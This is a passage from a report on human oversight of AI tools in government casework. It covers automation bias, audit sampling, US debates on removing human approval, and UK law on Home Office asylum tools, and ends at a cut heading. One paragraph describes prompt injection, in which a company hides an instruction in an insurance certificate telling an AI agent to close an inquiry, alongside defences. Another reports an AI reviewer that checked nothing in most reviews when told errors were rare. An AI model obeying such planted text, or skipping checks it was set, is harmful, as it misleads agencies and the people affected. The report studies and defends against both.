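These participants were not good at the task, however. In the larger experiment, people without the model scored an average of 0.750 on defendants, and people who saw its estimate averaged 0.774. About 32% of the defendants broke the terms of release, so someone who answered "30%" for every defendant would have scored 0.781. The experiment can't show whether an experienced judge would do better than these participants.

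The study also made it hard for participants to spot errors. The profiles contained little beyond race and gender that the model had not already used, so participants had almost nothing to check its estimates against. The researchers judged each estimate by what the defendant later did, so a 20% estimate counted as poor whenever the defendant was arrested, even if it was the best anyone could have made at the time.

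### Advice that fits a stereotype

In two experiments on assessing teachers, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance along with other evidence that conflicted with it. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. They found no evidence of automation bias.

In the second experiment, the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. Following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype is called selective adherence. The researchers did not find this pattern when they repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made officials more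 alert to discrimination.

Officials who follow a tool's advice selectively can turn even-handed advice into unequal decisions. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 100 claimants from each of two groups, and officials clear 70 people in one group but only 50 in the other. An audit of the software would show no difference between the groups. To find the disparity, the agency would also have to compare how often officials overrode the tool for each group.

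### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

The best evidence that officials catch errors comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline use a score from 1 to 20, produced by the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, to help decide which calls to investigate. The tool labels an investigation "mandatory" for calls with the highest risk that a child will be removed from home, but a worker can decline to investigate if a supervisor agrees.

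After the tool launched in August 2016, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so it displayed scores that were too low or too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out the correct scores and compared them with the staff's decisions. Their data covered 11,802 calls.

Staff used the tool but didn't rely on its score alone. After the launch, they investigated 71% of the calls that deserved the mandatory label, up from 58% before. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the calls whose score was too low, compared with about 30% of the others. Investigating the underscored calls seems to have been worthwhile, since among the families investigated in that range, social workers offered services to more than half of those whose score had been too low and 15% of the others.

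Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all calls labelled mandatory and 57% of those that should not have had the label, although some of the wrongly labelled families would probably have been investigated without it. Below the highest scores, staff treated calls with inflated scores much like calls with correct ones.

Staff were also well placed to catch this kind of fault, because the tool was using wrong inputs, while the worker had heard the call and could open the correct records. If the inputs had been right but the model had given too much weight to, say, a parent's past use of public services, staff could not have found the mistake by checking the records.

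### Why the results differ

Access to other information probably explains much of the difference between Allegheny and the online experiments. De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that the hotline staff had learned to judge calls before the tool existed, and ask whether workers hired after the launch would do as well. If not, the results of testing reviewers in the first year may no longer hold once the experienced staff have left.

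Officials should also find it easier to correct a tool on matters of fact than on predictions, provided they check. An official can look at a drawing to see whether it shows an upstairs window, but nobody can check in advance whether a family will come to the hotline's attention again. De-Arteaga and colleagues review earlier research that linked over-reliance to complex tasks and time pressure, and found less of it when people expected to have to justify their decisions.

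Experienced officials can misjudge a tool's output even when the stakes are high. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes London police officers who used live facial recognition and considered its matches correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States made the opposite mistake, often overriding a tool's recommendation to release a defendant. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

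*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than 100 studies, in which people and AI together did worse on average than whichever was better alone. Performance fell in tasks that involved making a decision and improved in tasks that involved creating something. Combining them also helped when people were better than the AI, and hurt when the AI was better.

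A better model can leave the people affected by decisions better off, even though it makes careless overrides more harmful. Wilson and colleagues conclude that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes, but this doesn't follow from the review, which compared each combination with the better of its two parts. In the earlier example, the official corrected 60% of the tool's errors and overruled 7% of its correct outputs. Suppose the agency buys a better tool, which is right in 980 cases out of 1,000, and the official behaves as before. The official corrects 12 errors and overrules 69 correct outputs, so 923 decisions are right. That is 57 fewer than the tool would get right alone, but 26 more than with the old tool.

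### What changes when the output is text

In all these experiments, people could compare a score or prediction with other evidence, but a summary often replaces that evidence. Hotline staff could correct a score because they had their own view of the case. They would have lost that view if software had condensed the call and records for them and left out an earlier injury.

Officials can't disagree with a fact that a summary leaves out, so the override rate for summaries could be close to zero even if the tool often omitted something important. An agency would need a different kind of experiment to measure the effect of such omissions. It could give three groups of officials the same asylum transcript, one with no summary, one with a complete summary, and one with a summary that omits a beating. If the last group granted asylum less often than the group with the complete summary, some officials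 must have relied on the summary instead of the transcript. With hypothetical grant rates of 60% for the complete summary and 45% for the incomplete one, about 170 officials in each of those two groups would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

A tool can also affect how much officials care about the things it highlights. In an experiment with 2,140 members of the public, seeing a risk score changed participants' estimates of risk and also made them more averse to it. In a simulated government loan programme, this added aversion reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%, which offset some of the benefit of better predictions. A summary that begins with the inconsistencies in an applicant's story might similarly make a caseworker more suspicious, even if every sentence is accurate, though the experiment did not test this.

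Drafts are easier to check than summaries, because an official can dispute their claims and proposed outcome. But people tend to stay close to a draft, as the Department for Transport's tests of its consultation tool suggested. The same tendency may have influenced the officers who approved PlanAssist reports unchanged.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) examines how people carry out such checks. Four groups of three experts, from psychology and computer science, were asked to review an LLM's marking of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer, and found this frustrating and ineffective. Others looked for overly generous marks, concentrated on borderline grades, or chose the answers that were easy and enjoyable to check.

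These were design workshops, so they show how reviewers approached the work but not how many errors they caught. Still, officials who review drafts in the order they find most pleasant may not reach the ones most likely to be wrong. An agency that knows where its tool tends to fail could direct reviewers to those parts.

### Does human oversight legitimise bad tools?

Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". Those seven generally expected reviewers to be able to disagree with the algorithm, to understand how it works, and to consider all the relevant information.

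Green argues that the evidence supports none of these expectations. People allowed to override an algorithm often do so in the wrong cases, explanations of how it works don't reliably help them, and they rely on its advice even after being told to verify it. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to find its mistakes, even though judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one.

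If reviewers can't oversee a tool effectively, promising human review makes a poor tool look safe enough to adopt. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court doubted the score's accuracy and fairness but relied on judges' discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that a score that can't change any sentence is useless, and that if it can change sentences, the court should have resolved its doubts before allowing its use. Wilson and colleagues use the term "humanwashing" for saying a system has a "human in the loop" to make it look good.

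The Allegheny results are the strongest counterevidence. Trained staff who had the original records and permission to disagree limited the harm from a faulty tool by overriding many of its errors. Green acknowledges this but gives more weight to the studies in which people failed. Many of those studies asked people to predict behaviour, often with no information beyond what the algorithm had, so they are less relevant to an officer who checks a draft planning report against the drawings.

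Imperfect oversight can also be worth having. If officials get 20% of cases wrong alone and 15% wrong with a tool, the tool has helped, even if they miss many of its errors. In Green's own experiments with Chen, people made better predictions with the risk score than without it. But an average can hide new harms, and the same experiments found that people used the score differently depending on race.

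Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm for important decisions, it should have to publish a justification for using it, including evidence that the planned oversight works, and win public approval. The proposal doesn't call for removing the human reviewer. The process would take time, and it is not obvious who should approve a small tool in a local council. But the demand for evidence is reasonable. The Allegheny study shows that good oversight is possible under certain conditions, and an agency that relies on the study should be able to show that its own reviewers work under similar conditions.

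### Remedies that researchers have tested

Green and Chen used their larger experiment to compare several ways of presenting a model's advice. They measured how much of the possible improvement each one achieved:

share achieved = (group's score − score without the model) ÷ (model's own score − score without the model)

When judging defendants, people who gave their own estimate before seeing the model's estimate scored 0.782 with their final answers. They therefore achieved 60% of the increase from 0.750 to 0.803, calculated as (0.782 − 0.750) ÷ (0.803 − 0.750).

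| What participants saw | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| The model's estimate | 46% | 68% |
| The model's estimate, after giving their own | 60% | 82% |
| The model's estimate, already filled in as the answer | No significant difference from the estimate alone | No significant difference from the estimate alone |
| The model's estimate, with the factors behind it | No significant difference from the estimate alone | No significant difference from the estimate alone |
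| The model's estimate, then the real outcome after each answer | 1% | 33% |

Having people make their own estimate before seeing the model's was the only change that raised accuracy. It also shrank the racial gap in how strongly the model pulled people's estimates upwards, from 0.38 to 0.07, where 1 would mean moving all the way to the model's estimate. But the gain in accuracy was small, from 0.774 to 0.782 for defendants, and people who decided first were no better at telling when the model was wrong. They rated it as more accurate when it had done worse. Some of the benefit came from practice, since even their first estimates were better than those of people who never saw the model.

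Officials who decide before seeing the tool's output do most of the work without its help. A planning officer who assesses an application before opening the draft report will save little time on the assessment. A caseworker who decides before reading a summary has to read the whole transcript, so the summary can only catch something they missed. Deciding first may still be worthwhile in difficult cases, or in a random sample to see how often the tool changes officials' minds.

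Some agencies require a written reason or a supervisor's approval for each override. This may deter careless overrides, but it also makes agreeing with the machine easier than overriding it. Requiring a short reason in either case would remove that imbalance but give officials more to write. Green lists such requirements among the measures that still need evaluation.

**Explanations** have mostly changed what people think of a tool rather than how well they decide. Showing people the factors behind the model's estimate did not significantly improve accuracy in either of Green and Chen's tasks. Green cites other studies in which explanations made people trust recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong or the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. In an experiment with 559 people, different kinds of explanation did help participants judge a risk model's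 accuracy or its fairness, which is useful for deciding whether to adopt it.

The Allegheny tool gave no explanations. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that a list of the inputs might have helped staff find the fault, but might also have discouraged them from opening the original records.

**Links to sources** lead officials to evidence that exists independently of the model. If a summary makes 20 points and each takes half a minute to check, following every link takes ten minutes, almost half of the 23 minutes that the Home Office's summaries saved. Links help only if officials open them, and they help catch false statements but not omissions.

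**Confidence displays** show the system's estimate of how likely an output is to be correct. They can raise trust without raising accuracy. Research that Green and Chen review found that people trusted an algorithm described as accurate even when it gave them random information. A display is useful only if its figures are right, so that about nine in ten of the outputs marked "90%" are correct. An agency would have to check this on its own cases. Even correct figures for each sentence in a summary wouldn't show whether the summary left something out.

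**Training** reduces some kinds of automation bias but does not eliminate it, according to the research Green cites. It can also reduce accuracy, as it did when Green and Chen told participants the real outcome after each risk estimate. Each outcome was a yes or no, and after the first one many participants began estimating the risk at 0% or 100%, although it was usually in between. Officials who hear only about their most dramatic mistakes might overreact in a similar way.

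The Allegheny staff had a different kind of training: they had practiced judging calls without a score. An agency could give new staff the same experience by having them decide some cases without the tool, and could continue this after they have learned the job. The agency would save no time on those cases, but reviewers would keep the skill they need to disagree with the tool for good reasons.

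## How much checking is needed and who has time for it

Even a skilled reviewer needs time for each case, so an agency has to decide how much checking it can afford. A simple formula gives the number of a tool's errors that reach a decision:

errors reaching a decision = N × e × (1 − r × d)

The number of errors left after review is N × e × (1 − r × d), where N is the number of cases, e is the tool's error rate, r is the share of cases that officials review, and d is the chance that they catch an error in a case they review. Suppose a tool handles 10,000 cases and gets 10% of them wrong. If officials review every case and catch 60% of the errors, 10,000 × 0.1 × (1 − 1 × 0.6) = 400 errors remain. If they review a random half of the cases, 700 remain.

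The 60% is an assumption. The Allegheny study and the online experiments showed that detection depends heavily on what else the reviewer knows. The formula also leaves out cases where reviewers wrongly overrule correct outputs, and these mistakes can cancel out the benefit of the review.

### The staff hours

At five minutes each, reviewing 10,000 cases takes 833 hours, about half a year's work for one person. Reviewers catch more if they spend longer, but with diminishing returns. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models this with a formula from search theory, in which each minute of checking finds the same share of the errors still left. If five minutes is enough to find 60% of them, the formula gives:

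| Minutes per case | Total hours | Errors caught | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 833 | 60% | 400 |
| 10 | 1,667 | 84% | 160 |
| 15 | 2,500 | 94% | 64 |

The first 833 hours remove 600 errors and the last 833 remove only 96.

Summaries take a long time to check, because a reviewer can find an omission only by reading the source. In the Home Office pilot, caseworkers needed about 72 minutes to review an asylum transcript without a summary and saved 23 minutes with one. Across 10,000 cases, the summaries would save 3,833 hours, but comparing every summary with its full transcript would take about 12,000. The time saved would be enough to fully check only 32% of the summaries. If those checks caught 60% of the errors in the summaries they covered, 81% of all errors would remain.

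A caseworker who reads the whole transcript anyway could check the summary at the same time. However, *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing that calls for the tools to be suspended, reports that caseworkers do not have to check the AI's output against the original. The minister has said that caseworkers must read all the evidence. Both statements can be true, because someone can read both documents without comparing them.

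Better software can make checking faster. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) cites an earlier study in which highlighting the source text reduced the time legal experts spent editing. The highlighting also made them trust the output more, which helps only if the output is reliable.

Faster drafting can't remove the time a review takes. Lijo gives an example from GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, where an expert needs 404 minutes to do a task and about 109 to review a model's attempt. Even if the model produced its draft instantly, the work could go at most 3.7 times as fast.

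### When checking is worth the time

Lijo also calculates the error rate below which checking takes more time than it saves:

break-even error rate = time to find an error ÷ (time lost if it escapes − time to repair it)

In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 to repair, and 600 to sort out if it is missed. Checking is worthwhile if the tool is wrong in more than 5 ÷ (600 − 10) = 0.85% of cases.

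How much checking is needed depends heavily on whose time the agency counts. If a wrongly refused applicant spends weeks on an appeal but the agency counts only the 60 minutes its own staff spend on it, the break-even error rate rises to 10%. The agency would then see no reason to check a tool that gets one case in eleven wrong. Time also can't measure the harm to someone who loses their home or is sent back to a dangerous country.

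### When there are more cases than reviewers can handle

Suppose five reviewers each have six hours a day for checking. At ten minutes a case, they can review 180 cases a day and will miss 16% of the errors. If a new tool doubles the output to 360 drafts a day, they have five minutes for each and miss 40%. If 10% of drafts contain an error, the number of errors that get through rises about fivefold, from three a day to 14, although every draft still gets a signature.

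*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes nominal when reviewers persistently receive more material than they can check, and proposes limiting how much enters review. A benefits agency can't turn applicants away, but it can cap how many drafts each official signs in a day. This makes the queue longer, which also hurts applicants.

*Human Oversight and Overload* (2026) collects reports from software engineers, some of whom found that reviewing and repairing AI-generated code took more effort than the AI had saved. Pressure to work faster can also lower quality when no AI is involved. The Electronic Immigration Network (EIN) reports that inspectors found a strong focus on productivity had contributed to worse asylum decisions in the UK.

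### What a sample can show

An agency that can't check everything can audit a random sample. The sample size depends on the expected error rate (e) and the margin of error the agency will accept (m):

sample size = 1.96² × e × (1 − e) ÷ m²

To estimate a 10% error rate to within three percentage points, with the usual 95% confidence, the agency needs to check 384 cases (3.84 × 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 0.03²). To estimate it to within one point, the agency needs to check nearly 3,500.

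An agency needs to check about the same number of cases whether it handles 10,000 or a million, so the share checked is a poor guide to how good an audit is. Specialists checked an estimated 0.3% of the Home Office's new asylum summaries, according to Open Rights Group, but those 203 summaries are enough to estimate the failure rate to within about six percentage points if the specialists chose them at random. The inspectors' report on asylum casework mentions a smaller exercise that sampled 47 of 348 cases. An estimate from that sample could be off by 13 points in either direction.

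If an audit finds no errors at all, the true rate could still be above zero. The chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − e)^n, and this falls to 5% when e is roughly 3 ÷ n:

| Cases checked, with no errors found | Highest error rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

A manager who has looked at 30 good drafts can't rule out that one in ten is wrong. To show that a tool is below Lijo's 0.85% threshold, an agency would need 352 checks without an error, all on the same kind of task. The agency should start counting again when the supplier changes the model.

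Auditors also miss errors. If they catch only 60% of them, a tool that is wrong in 10% of cases will seem to be wrong in 6%. Auditors therefore need more time per case than ordinary reviewers have.

A random sample may also contain too few cases from a small group to estimate the error rate for that group. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 asylum interviews were in a rare language, and the tool gets 29% of these wrong but only 9% of the others. The overall error rate is 10%, and a sample of 384 would include only about 19 of the rare-language interviews. In a stratified sample, the agency draws a set number from each group, perhaps 200. To get the overall rate, it then has to weight the results by group size, because averaging the two rates would give 19% instead of 10%.

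Audits do little for people outside the sample. If 10,000 cases contained 1,000 errors, checking 384 cases would uncover about 38 errors, and the other 962 would stand unless the agency reviewed more cases. This is why the ICO does not treat spot checks as meaningful human involvement in the decisions nobody checked.

### Planted errors and rules for stopping

An ordinary audit estimates how often the tool is wrong. To measure what share of those errors reviewers catch (d), the agency can plant known errors, as suggested earlier for PlanAssist. If officials correct 60 of 100 planted errors, d is probably between 50% and 70%. The agency can then estimate how many real errors officials missed. If they corrected 600 real errors in 10,000 cases, there were probably about 600 ÷ 0.6 = 1,000 errors in total, so about 400 got through.

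This works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. Lijo planted wrong figures in short financial briefs and had an AI model review them. When the model could look up only a limited number of figures, it caught 89% of the figures taken from the wrong company but only 44–67% of the other kinds of error. People also tend to overlook things they rarely encounter, so planting many errors may make reviewers more alert than usual and make the estimate of d too high. For the same reason, reviewers may become less alert when a better tool makes fewer errors.

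Reviewers also need to know the current error rate. In Lijo's experiment, the drafts were wrong 30% of the time. When told this, the AI reviewer let no errors through. When told that the rate was 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained a wrong figure. The experiment did not involve people, but agencies that use one model to check another could have the same problem.

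An audit is most useful if the agency decides in advance what result would make it stop using the tool. For example, it could check 100 random cases a week and suspend the tool if 16 or more are wrong. If the true error rate is an acceptable 10%, the sample will reach that threshold by chance in about 4% of weeks, or about twice a year. If the rate has jumped to 20%, the agency has an 87% chance of noticing in the first week. Some errors, such as attaching a stranger's criminal record to a defendant, may justify stopping after a single case.

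Someone also needs the authority to apply the rule. *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance* (2026), an opinion article in FedScoop, argues that agencies must designate officials who can suspend a system. Suspending a system only prevents further errors, so the agency also has to decide which earlier cases to reopen.

### Approving cases, monitoring exceptions or reviewing totals

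An agency can have officials approve every case, look only at cases that the software marks as unusual, or review overall results. The table compares these options for 10,000 cases containing 1,000 errors. It assumes that the 2,000 cases marked as unusual contain half the errors, that officials spend five minutes on a case and catch 60% of the errors, and that auditors spend an hour on a case and catch all of them.

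| Form of supervision | Cases examined | Hours | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every case | 10,000 | 833 | 400 |
| Monitoring exceptions | 2,000 | 167 | 700 |
| Reviewing totals, with a random audit | 384 | 384 | 962 |

Monitoring exceptions catches the most errors per hour in this example, but only because the software marks the right cases well. It fails when an error looks ordinary, as a summary with a missing fact usually does. The approach appeals to agencies that run many AI agents. In *Putting AI Agents to Work Across Federal Missions*, a 2026 interview with MeriTalk, Dave Erickson argues that agencies will not have enough "human eyes" to monitor every agent and should have software detect irregularities. Erickson works for Elastic, which sells monitoring software, but the arithmetic supports his claim that agencies will have too few people to do the monitoring.

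Reviewing totals can reveal a pattern that officials approving single cases would miss, even though it looks useless in the table. If 600 of the 1,000 errors come from one outdated map, each official might correct a few of them and never report the cause. An auditor who sees all the results could have the map replaced, which would prevent about 600 errors in the next 10,000 cases.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or correct outputs, their reasons and the time they spend, but warns that a high correction rate does not prove that oversight is good. Complaints may also be few because people don't know how to object or are afraid to, so a low number does not prove that the decisions are good.

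An agency could also combine these methods by having officials approve all refusals, monitor exceptions among the approvals, and audit a random sample of both.

### The US debate over removing case-by-case review

Several US officials said in 2026 that having a person approve each step is no longer realistic. In May, Ankur Saini, the chief technology officer for several units of the Department of Transportation, said that for some uses the human would have to "get out of the loop" or would always be the "limiting factor". His example was the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking and bus companies. According to FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop*, the agency handles about 500,000 inspections a year, covers some 7 million drivers, and believes that many fraudulent companies escape scrutiny. Saini wants AI agents to request documents from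 companies and take over other low-risk tasks. He did not propose handing over whole jobs, and acknowledged that the government must be able to explain its decisions.

Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* that Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, said in October that cuts to staff and contract support made keeping a human in the loop "untenable". Rojas wants tools to do the work and report back, but only with minimal access rights and continuous monitoring. He was mainly discussing agents on the department's computer networks, not decisions on farmers' applications.

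At the same event, Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection said that a human must always be in the loop. Phogat's reasons were mostly about security, including the risk of personal or law enforcement information leaving the agency's networks, according to MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026). Phogat also argued that whoever hands over a dangerous tool remains responsible for what happens.

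Others who seemed to disagree with Saini were partly answering a different question, which was whether AI would replace people. Tiffany Swygert of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs public health insurance, said the agency would never replace humans because its work is too complex. Melody Bell, who heads an Energy Department business centre for environmental clean-up, said it would never take people "out of the equation". An agency could keep all its staff and still let an AI agent send a routine letter without a person's approval.

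*AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026) reports that Representative Nikki Budzinski said some Department of Veterans Affairs employees had seen the department's claims technology produce incorrect information. Keeping human processors guards against such errors only if they have time to catch them.

The case for removing approvals is strongest for tasks that are frequent, easy to reverse and nearly harmless if they go wrong. If an agent sent one document request per inspection and an official spent two minutes approving each, the 500,000 approvals would take 16,667 hours, or about ten full-time jobs. Those ten people would probably achieve more by investigating suspicious companies. But although a staff shortage can prevent an agency from reviewing every case, it is not evidence that the cases are safe to leave unreviewed. Rojas's security controls would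 not detect a badly reasoned refusal if the agent had permission to send it.

In its August AI policy, the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) requires a qualified employee to review and validate AI results used for a "final DOT action document". For other uses, the required oversight depends on how often and how persistently the department uses the AI, and with what impact. The stricter rule would presumably cover a penalty but may not cover a routine document request.

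### When agents contact people themselves

When a tool only drafts a letter, an official can correct a mistake before anyone outside the agency sees it. If an agent sends the letter itself, the mistake immediately creates work for someone else. Suppose 2% of the 500,000 document requests went to the wrong company or were for documents the agency already had. If each took an hour to answer, companies would spend 10,000 hours on them, which is 60% of the approval time the agency saved.

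Whether a request is harmless also depends on what follows it. An agent might ask a trucking company for proof of insurance, record that no answer came within 14 days, and open an investigation. Each step seems minor, but the company may have moved or sent the proof in a format the agent could not read. Under Robodebt, a request for information could turn into a debt when people didn't respond.

Agents can also affect which evidence exists. If an agent decides which companies to question, the official won't know about a fraudulent company that the agent never contacted.

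*Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys* (2026), another opinion article in FedScoop, proposes matching the controls to what an agent can do:

| Authority | What the system may do | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Read approved information and propose outputs | Ordinary accuracy and privacy checks, with a person acting on the output |
| Bounded | Take reversible actions in a limited environment | Minimal access, short-lived credentials and a full log |
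| Consequential | Contact outsiders without review, change important records or make decisions with legal effects | Independent evaluation, strong isolation, continuous monitoring and a fast way to withdraw access |

Under this scheme, sending document requests without review would need the strictest controls, although Saini calls it low-risk. Those controls seem excessive for a polite reminder with no deadline, but reasonable for a request that can lead to a penalty.

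A company could also hide instructions in its reply, as people can in consultation responses. For example, it could use a sentence in an insurance certificate to tell the agent to close the inquiry. At the October event, Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal called this kind of attack, known as prompt injection, a realistic threat. He recommends placing controls outside the model, giving each agent only the access it needs, and providing a "kill switch".

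Reading an agent's log afterwards does not easily replace approving its actions. In three user studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but important errors when they checked a long list of steps. A redesigned display reduced the time they took to find errors, but the paper also found that seeing the steps could encourage people to rely on the agent too much.

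An agency could instead approve the wording, deadlines and selection criteria once, limit how many requests the agent sends each day, and audit a random sample that includes companies the agent did not contact. A person would have to review the file and confirm that the request had arrived before the agency counted a missing reply against anyone.

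## Who answers for a decision that AI helped prepare

Some errors will get through however an agency organises its checks, and someone then has to explain them. Suppose an AI summary of an asylum interview leaves out a beating, and the caseworker refuses the claim, believing that the applicant reported threats but no violence. The caseworker made the mistake, but other people chose the tool, wrote its instructions, built the model and decided how much time caseworkers could spend on a claim.

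### From the caseworker to the supplier

The table shows roughly how responsibility divides in the British asylum system.

| | What they control | What they can explain | Who can question them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | What they read, and the outcome | The reasons for this refusal | Managers |
| Manager | Targets, training and quality checks | How much time and checking a claim gets | Senior officials and inspectors |
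| Minister | Whether the department uses the tool, and under what rules | The policy | Parliament and the courts |
| Team that configured the tool | The prompt, the choice of model and the tests | What the tool treats as important, and how often it fails | Mostly people inside the department |
| Supplier | The model and its training | How it built the model | The department, and regulators on some matters |

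The people who know most about why the summary left out the beating are the hardest for outsiders to question. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group, reports that the Home Office refused to publish the summarisation prompt because of concerns about cyber security and abuse of the system. When the group asked about training data, the Home Office replied that the data was proprietary to the organisations that created it.

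Parliament can question the minister, but the minister depends on what officials report. Between March and August 2026, two MPs asked ministers eleven written questions and wrote them two letters about the tools. Open Rights Group found that ministers' letters and the department's replies to freedom of information requests conflicted on how the department had trained caseworkers and tested the tools.

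An appeal can correct a wrong refusal without anyone learning what caused it. The tribunal considers the applicant's claim afresh, so the judge does not need to find out whether the caseworker relied on a summary.

The team that configures a tool can also influence how carefully officials use it. The campaign group Privacy International has complained to the data protection regulator about two other Home Office tools. One recommends action on people liable to removal, and the other recommends whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing GPS tags. The complaint alleges that "design nudges" encourage caseworkers to accept the recommendations with little scrutiny, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*. If that is right, the people who designed the tools' interfaces share responsibility for recommendations accepted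 in this way.

### What public law requires

In the UK, someone affected by a public decision can ask a court for judicial review. The judge mainly examines whether the public body reached its decision lawfully, not whether it made the best choice. In an opinion for Open Rights Group, the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson applied the main legal duties to the Home Office's two asylum tools.

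When Parliament gives a power to a minister, the minister can't hand it to someone else. Taken literally, this would require the home secretary to read every asylum claim. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a case about the wartime requisition of a factory, the Court of Appeal accepted that officials can act in a minister's name. The law treats the official's decision as the minister's own, and the minister answers to Parliament for it.

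The Carltona principle covers a department's officials, but the courts have not yet settled how it applies when officials rely on AI. The barristers wrote in their opinion that, from what was publicly known, Home Office caseworkers seemed to be using the tools as an aid and keeping their own judgement, rather than handing decisions to software. They added that this could change depending on how caseworkers use the tools in practice.

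The opinion is more critical on the duty to consider everything relevant, which in an asylum claim includes the applicant's testimony and the evidence about their country. The barristers argue that the caseworker must take each relevant fact into account, even if a tool has already done so. A caseworker who relies on a summary that omits the beating therefore probably fails this duty, while one who reads the whole transcript meets it even if the summary is bad.

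Officials must also take reasonable steps to find out what they need to know. Lawyers call this the Tameside duty, after a dispute in the 1970s between the education secretary and Tameside council. For a caseworker, it could mean opening the transcript when a summary is unclear. The barristers' opinion applies the duty mainly to the department. In their view, the department should have measured how often the tools are inaccurate and whether they affect the quality of decisions, tested them for bias, compared them with alternatives, and kept monitoring them after the rollout. The duty covers the work of the team that configured the tool, but the minister has to defend that work in court.

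A court can also set aside a decision that rests on a mistake about an important fact, if the mistake made the decision unfair. If the refusal says the applicant never mentioned violence but the transcript records a beating, the mistake is easy to prove, provided someone compares the two.

Public bodies must act fairly, which often includes giving reasons. In asylum cases, the courts expect the reasons to show that the official properly considered every factor in the applicant's favour. An official who has read only an AI summary can still write a fluent refusal, but it won't discuss a beating that the summary left out.

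The barristers go further and argue that fairness entitles applicants to know that the Home Office is using AI on their claim and to see what it produced. They consider the failure to tell applicants "likely to be unlawful". They accept that a summary could help a busy judge prepare for a hearing, because the parties can point out what it missed. An applicant has no similar chance to correct a summary before the caseworker decides. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that immigration judges are already approved to use Microsoft's Copilot for summaries, though not for analysis, and remain solely responsible for their rulings.

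### The government's answer and later rulings

The opinion is legal advice to a campaign group, not a ruling. The barristers signed it in February 2026, two months before the summarisation tool went into full use, and relied on public information. Some of that evidence was weak. The pilot found that 9% of summaries were faulty, but specialists had removed those before caseworkers could use them. The 5% of users who doubted the search tool were only two people. Illingworth reports that 45 of 203 summaries failed a first review in checks after the rollout, and this evidence would have supported the argument better.

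The barristers also found no clear guidance telling caseworkers to consider all the original material. Yet their opinion quotes a Home Office reply that the tool does not remove the requirement to review the full transcript. This requirement does little if managers don't enforce it, but it makes it harder to argue that the tool is unlawful in every case.

The government says that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that the tools only help them navigate interview records and policy information. A spokesperson told WIRED that the tools "cannot be used in isolation", according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). This answers the criticism that decisions are being delegated to AI, but not the other concerns, because a caseworker can make a decision personally and still base it on an incomplete summary.

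No court appears to have ruled on either tool by early December 2026. Two rulings on other Home Office policies suggest that judges may be reluctant to condemn a whole system. In one, the High Court upheld the department's refusal to give people any proof of their immigration status outside its online system. Faults in that system had prevented the two people who brought the case from claiming benefits, one for six months and the other for nine. The judge treated the balance between the system's general advantages and the hardship to individuals as primarily a political matter, according to Computer Weekly's *High Court dismisses judicial review against eVisa system*.

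The other ruling, on 4 December, concerned asylum accommodation at a former military camp. The judge rejected the idea that the law holds the Home Office to a general standard of openness, according to LBC's *Group loses second legal challenge over military site housing asylum seekers*. This weakens any argument based on transparency in general more than it weakens the claim that fairness requires the department to show an applicant the summary of their own interview.

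A challenge to a single refusal therefore seems more likely to succeed than a challenge to the tools as a whole, particularly if the applicant can point to a fact in the transcript that the caseworker ignored. But applicants don't know that the Home Office used AI, so they may not think to look for such an omission.

### Reasons and records in the United States

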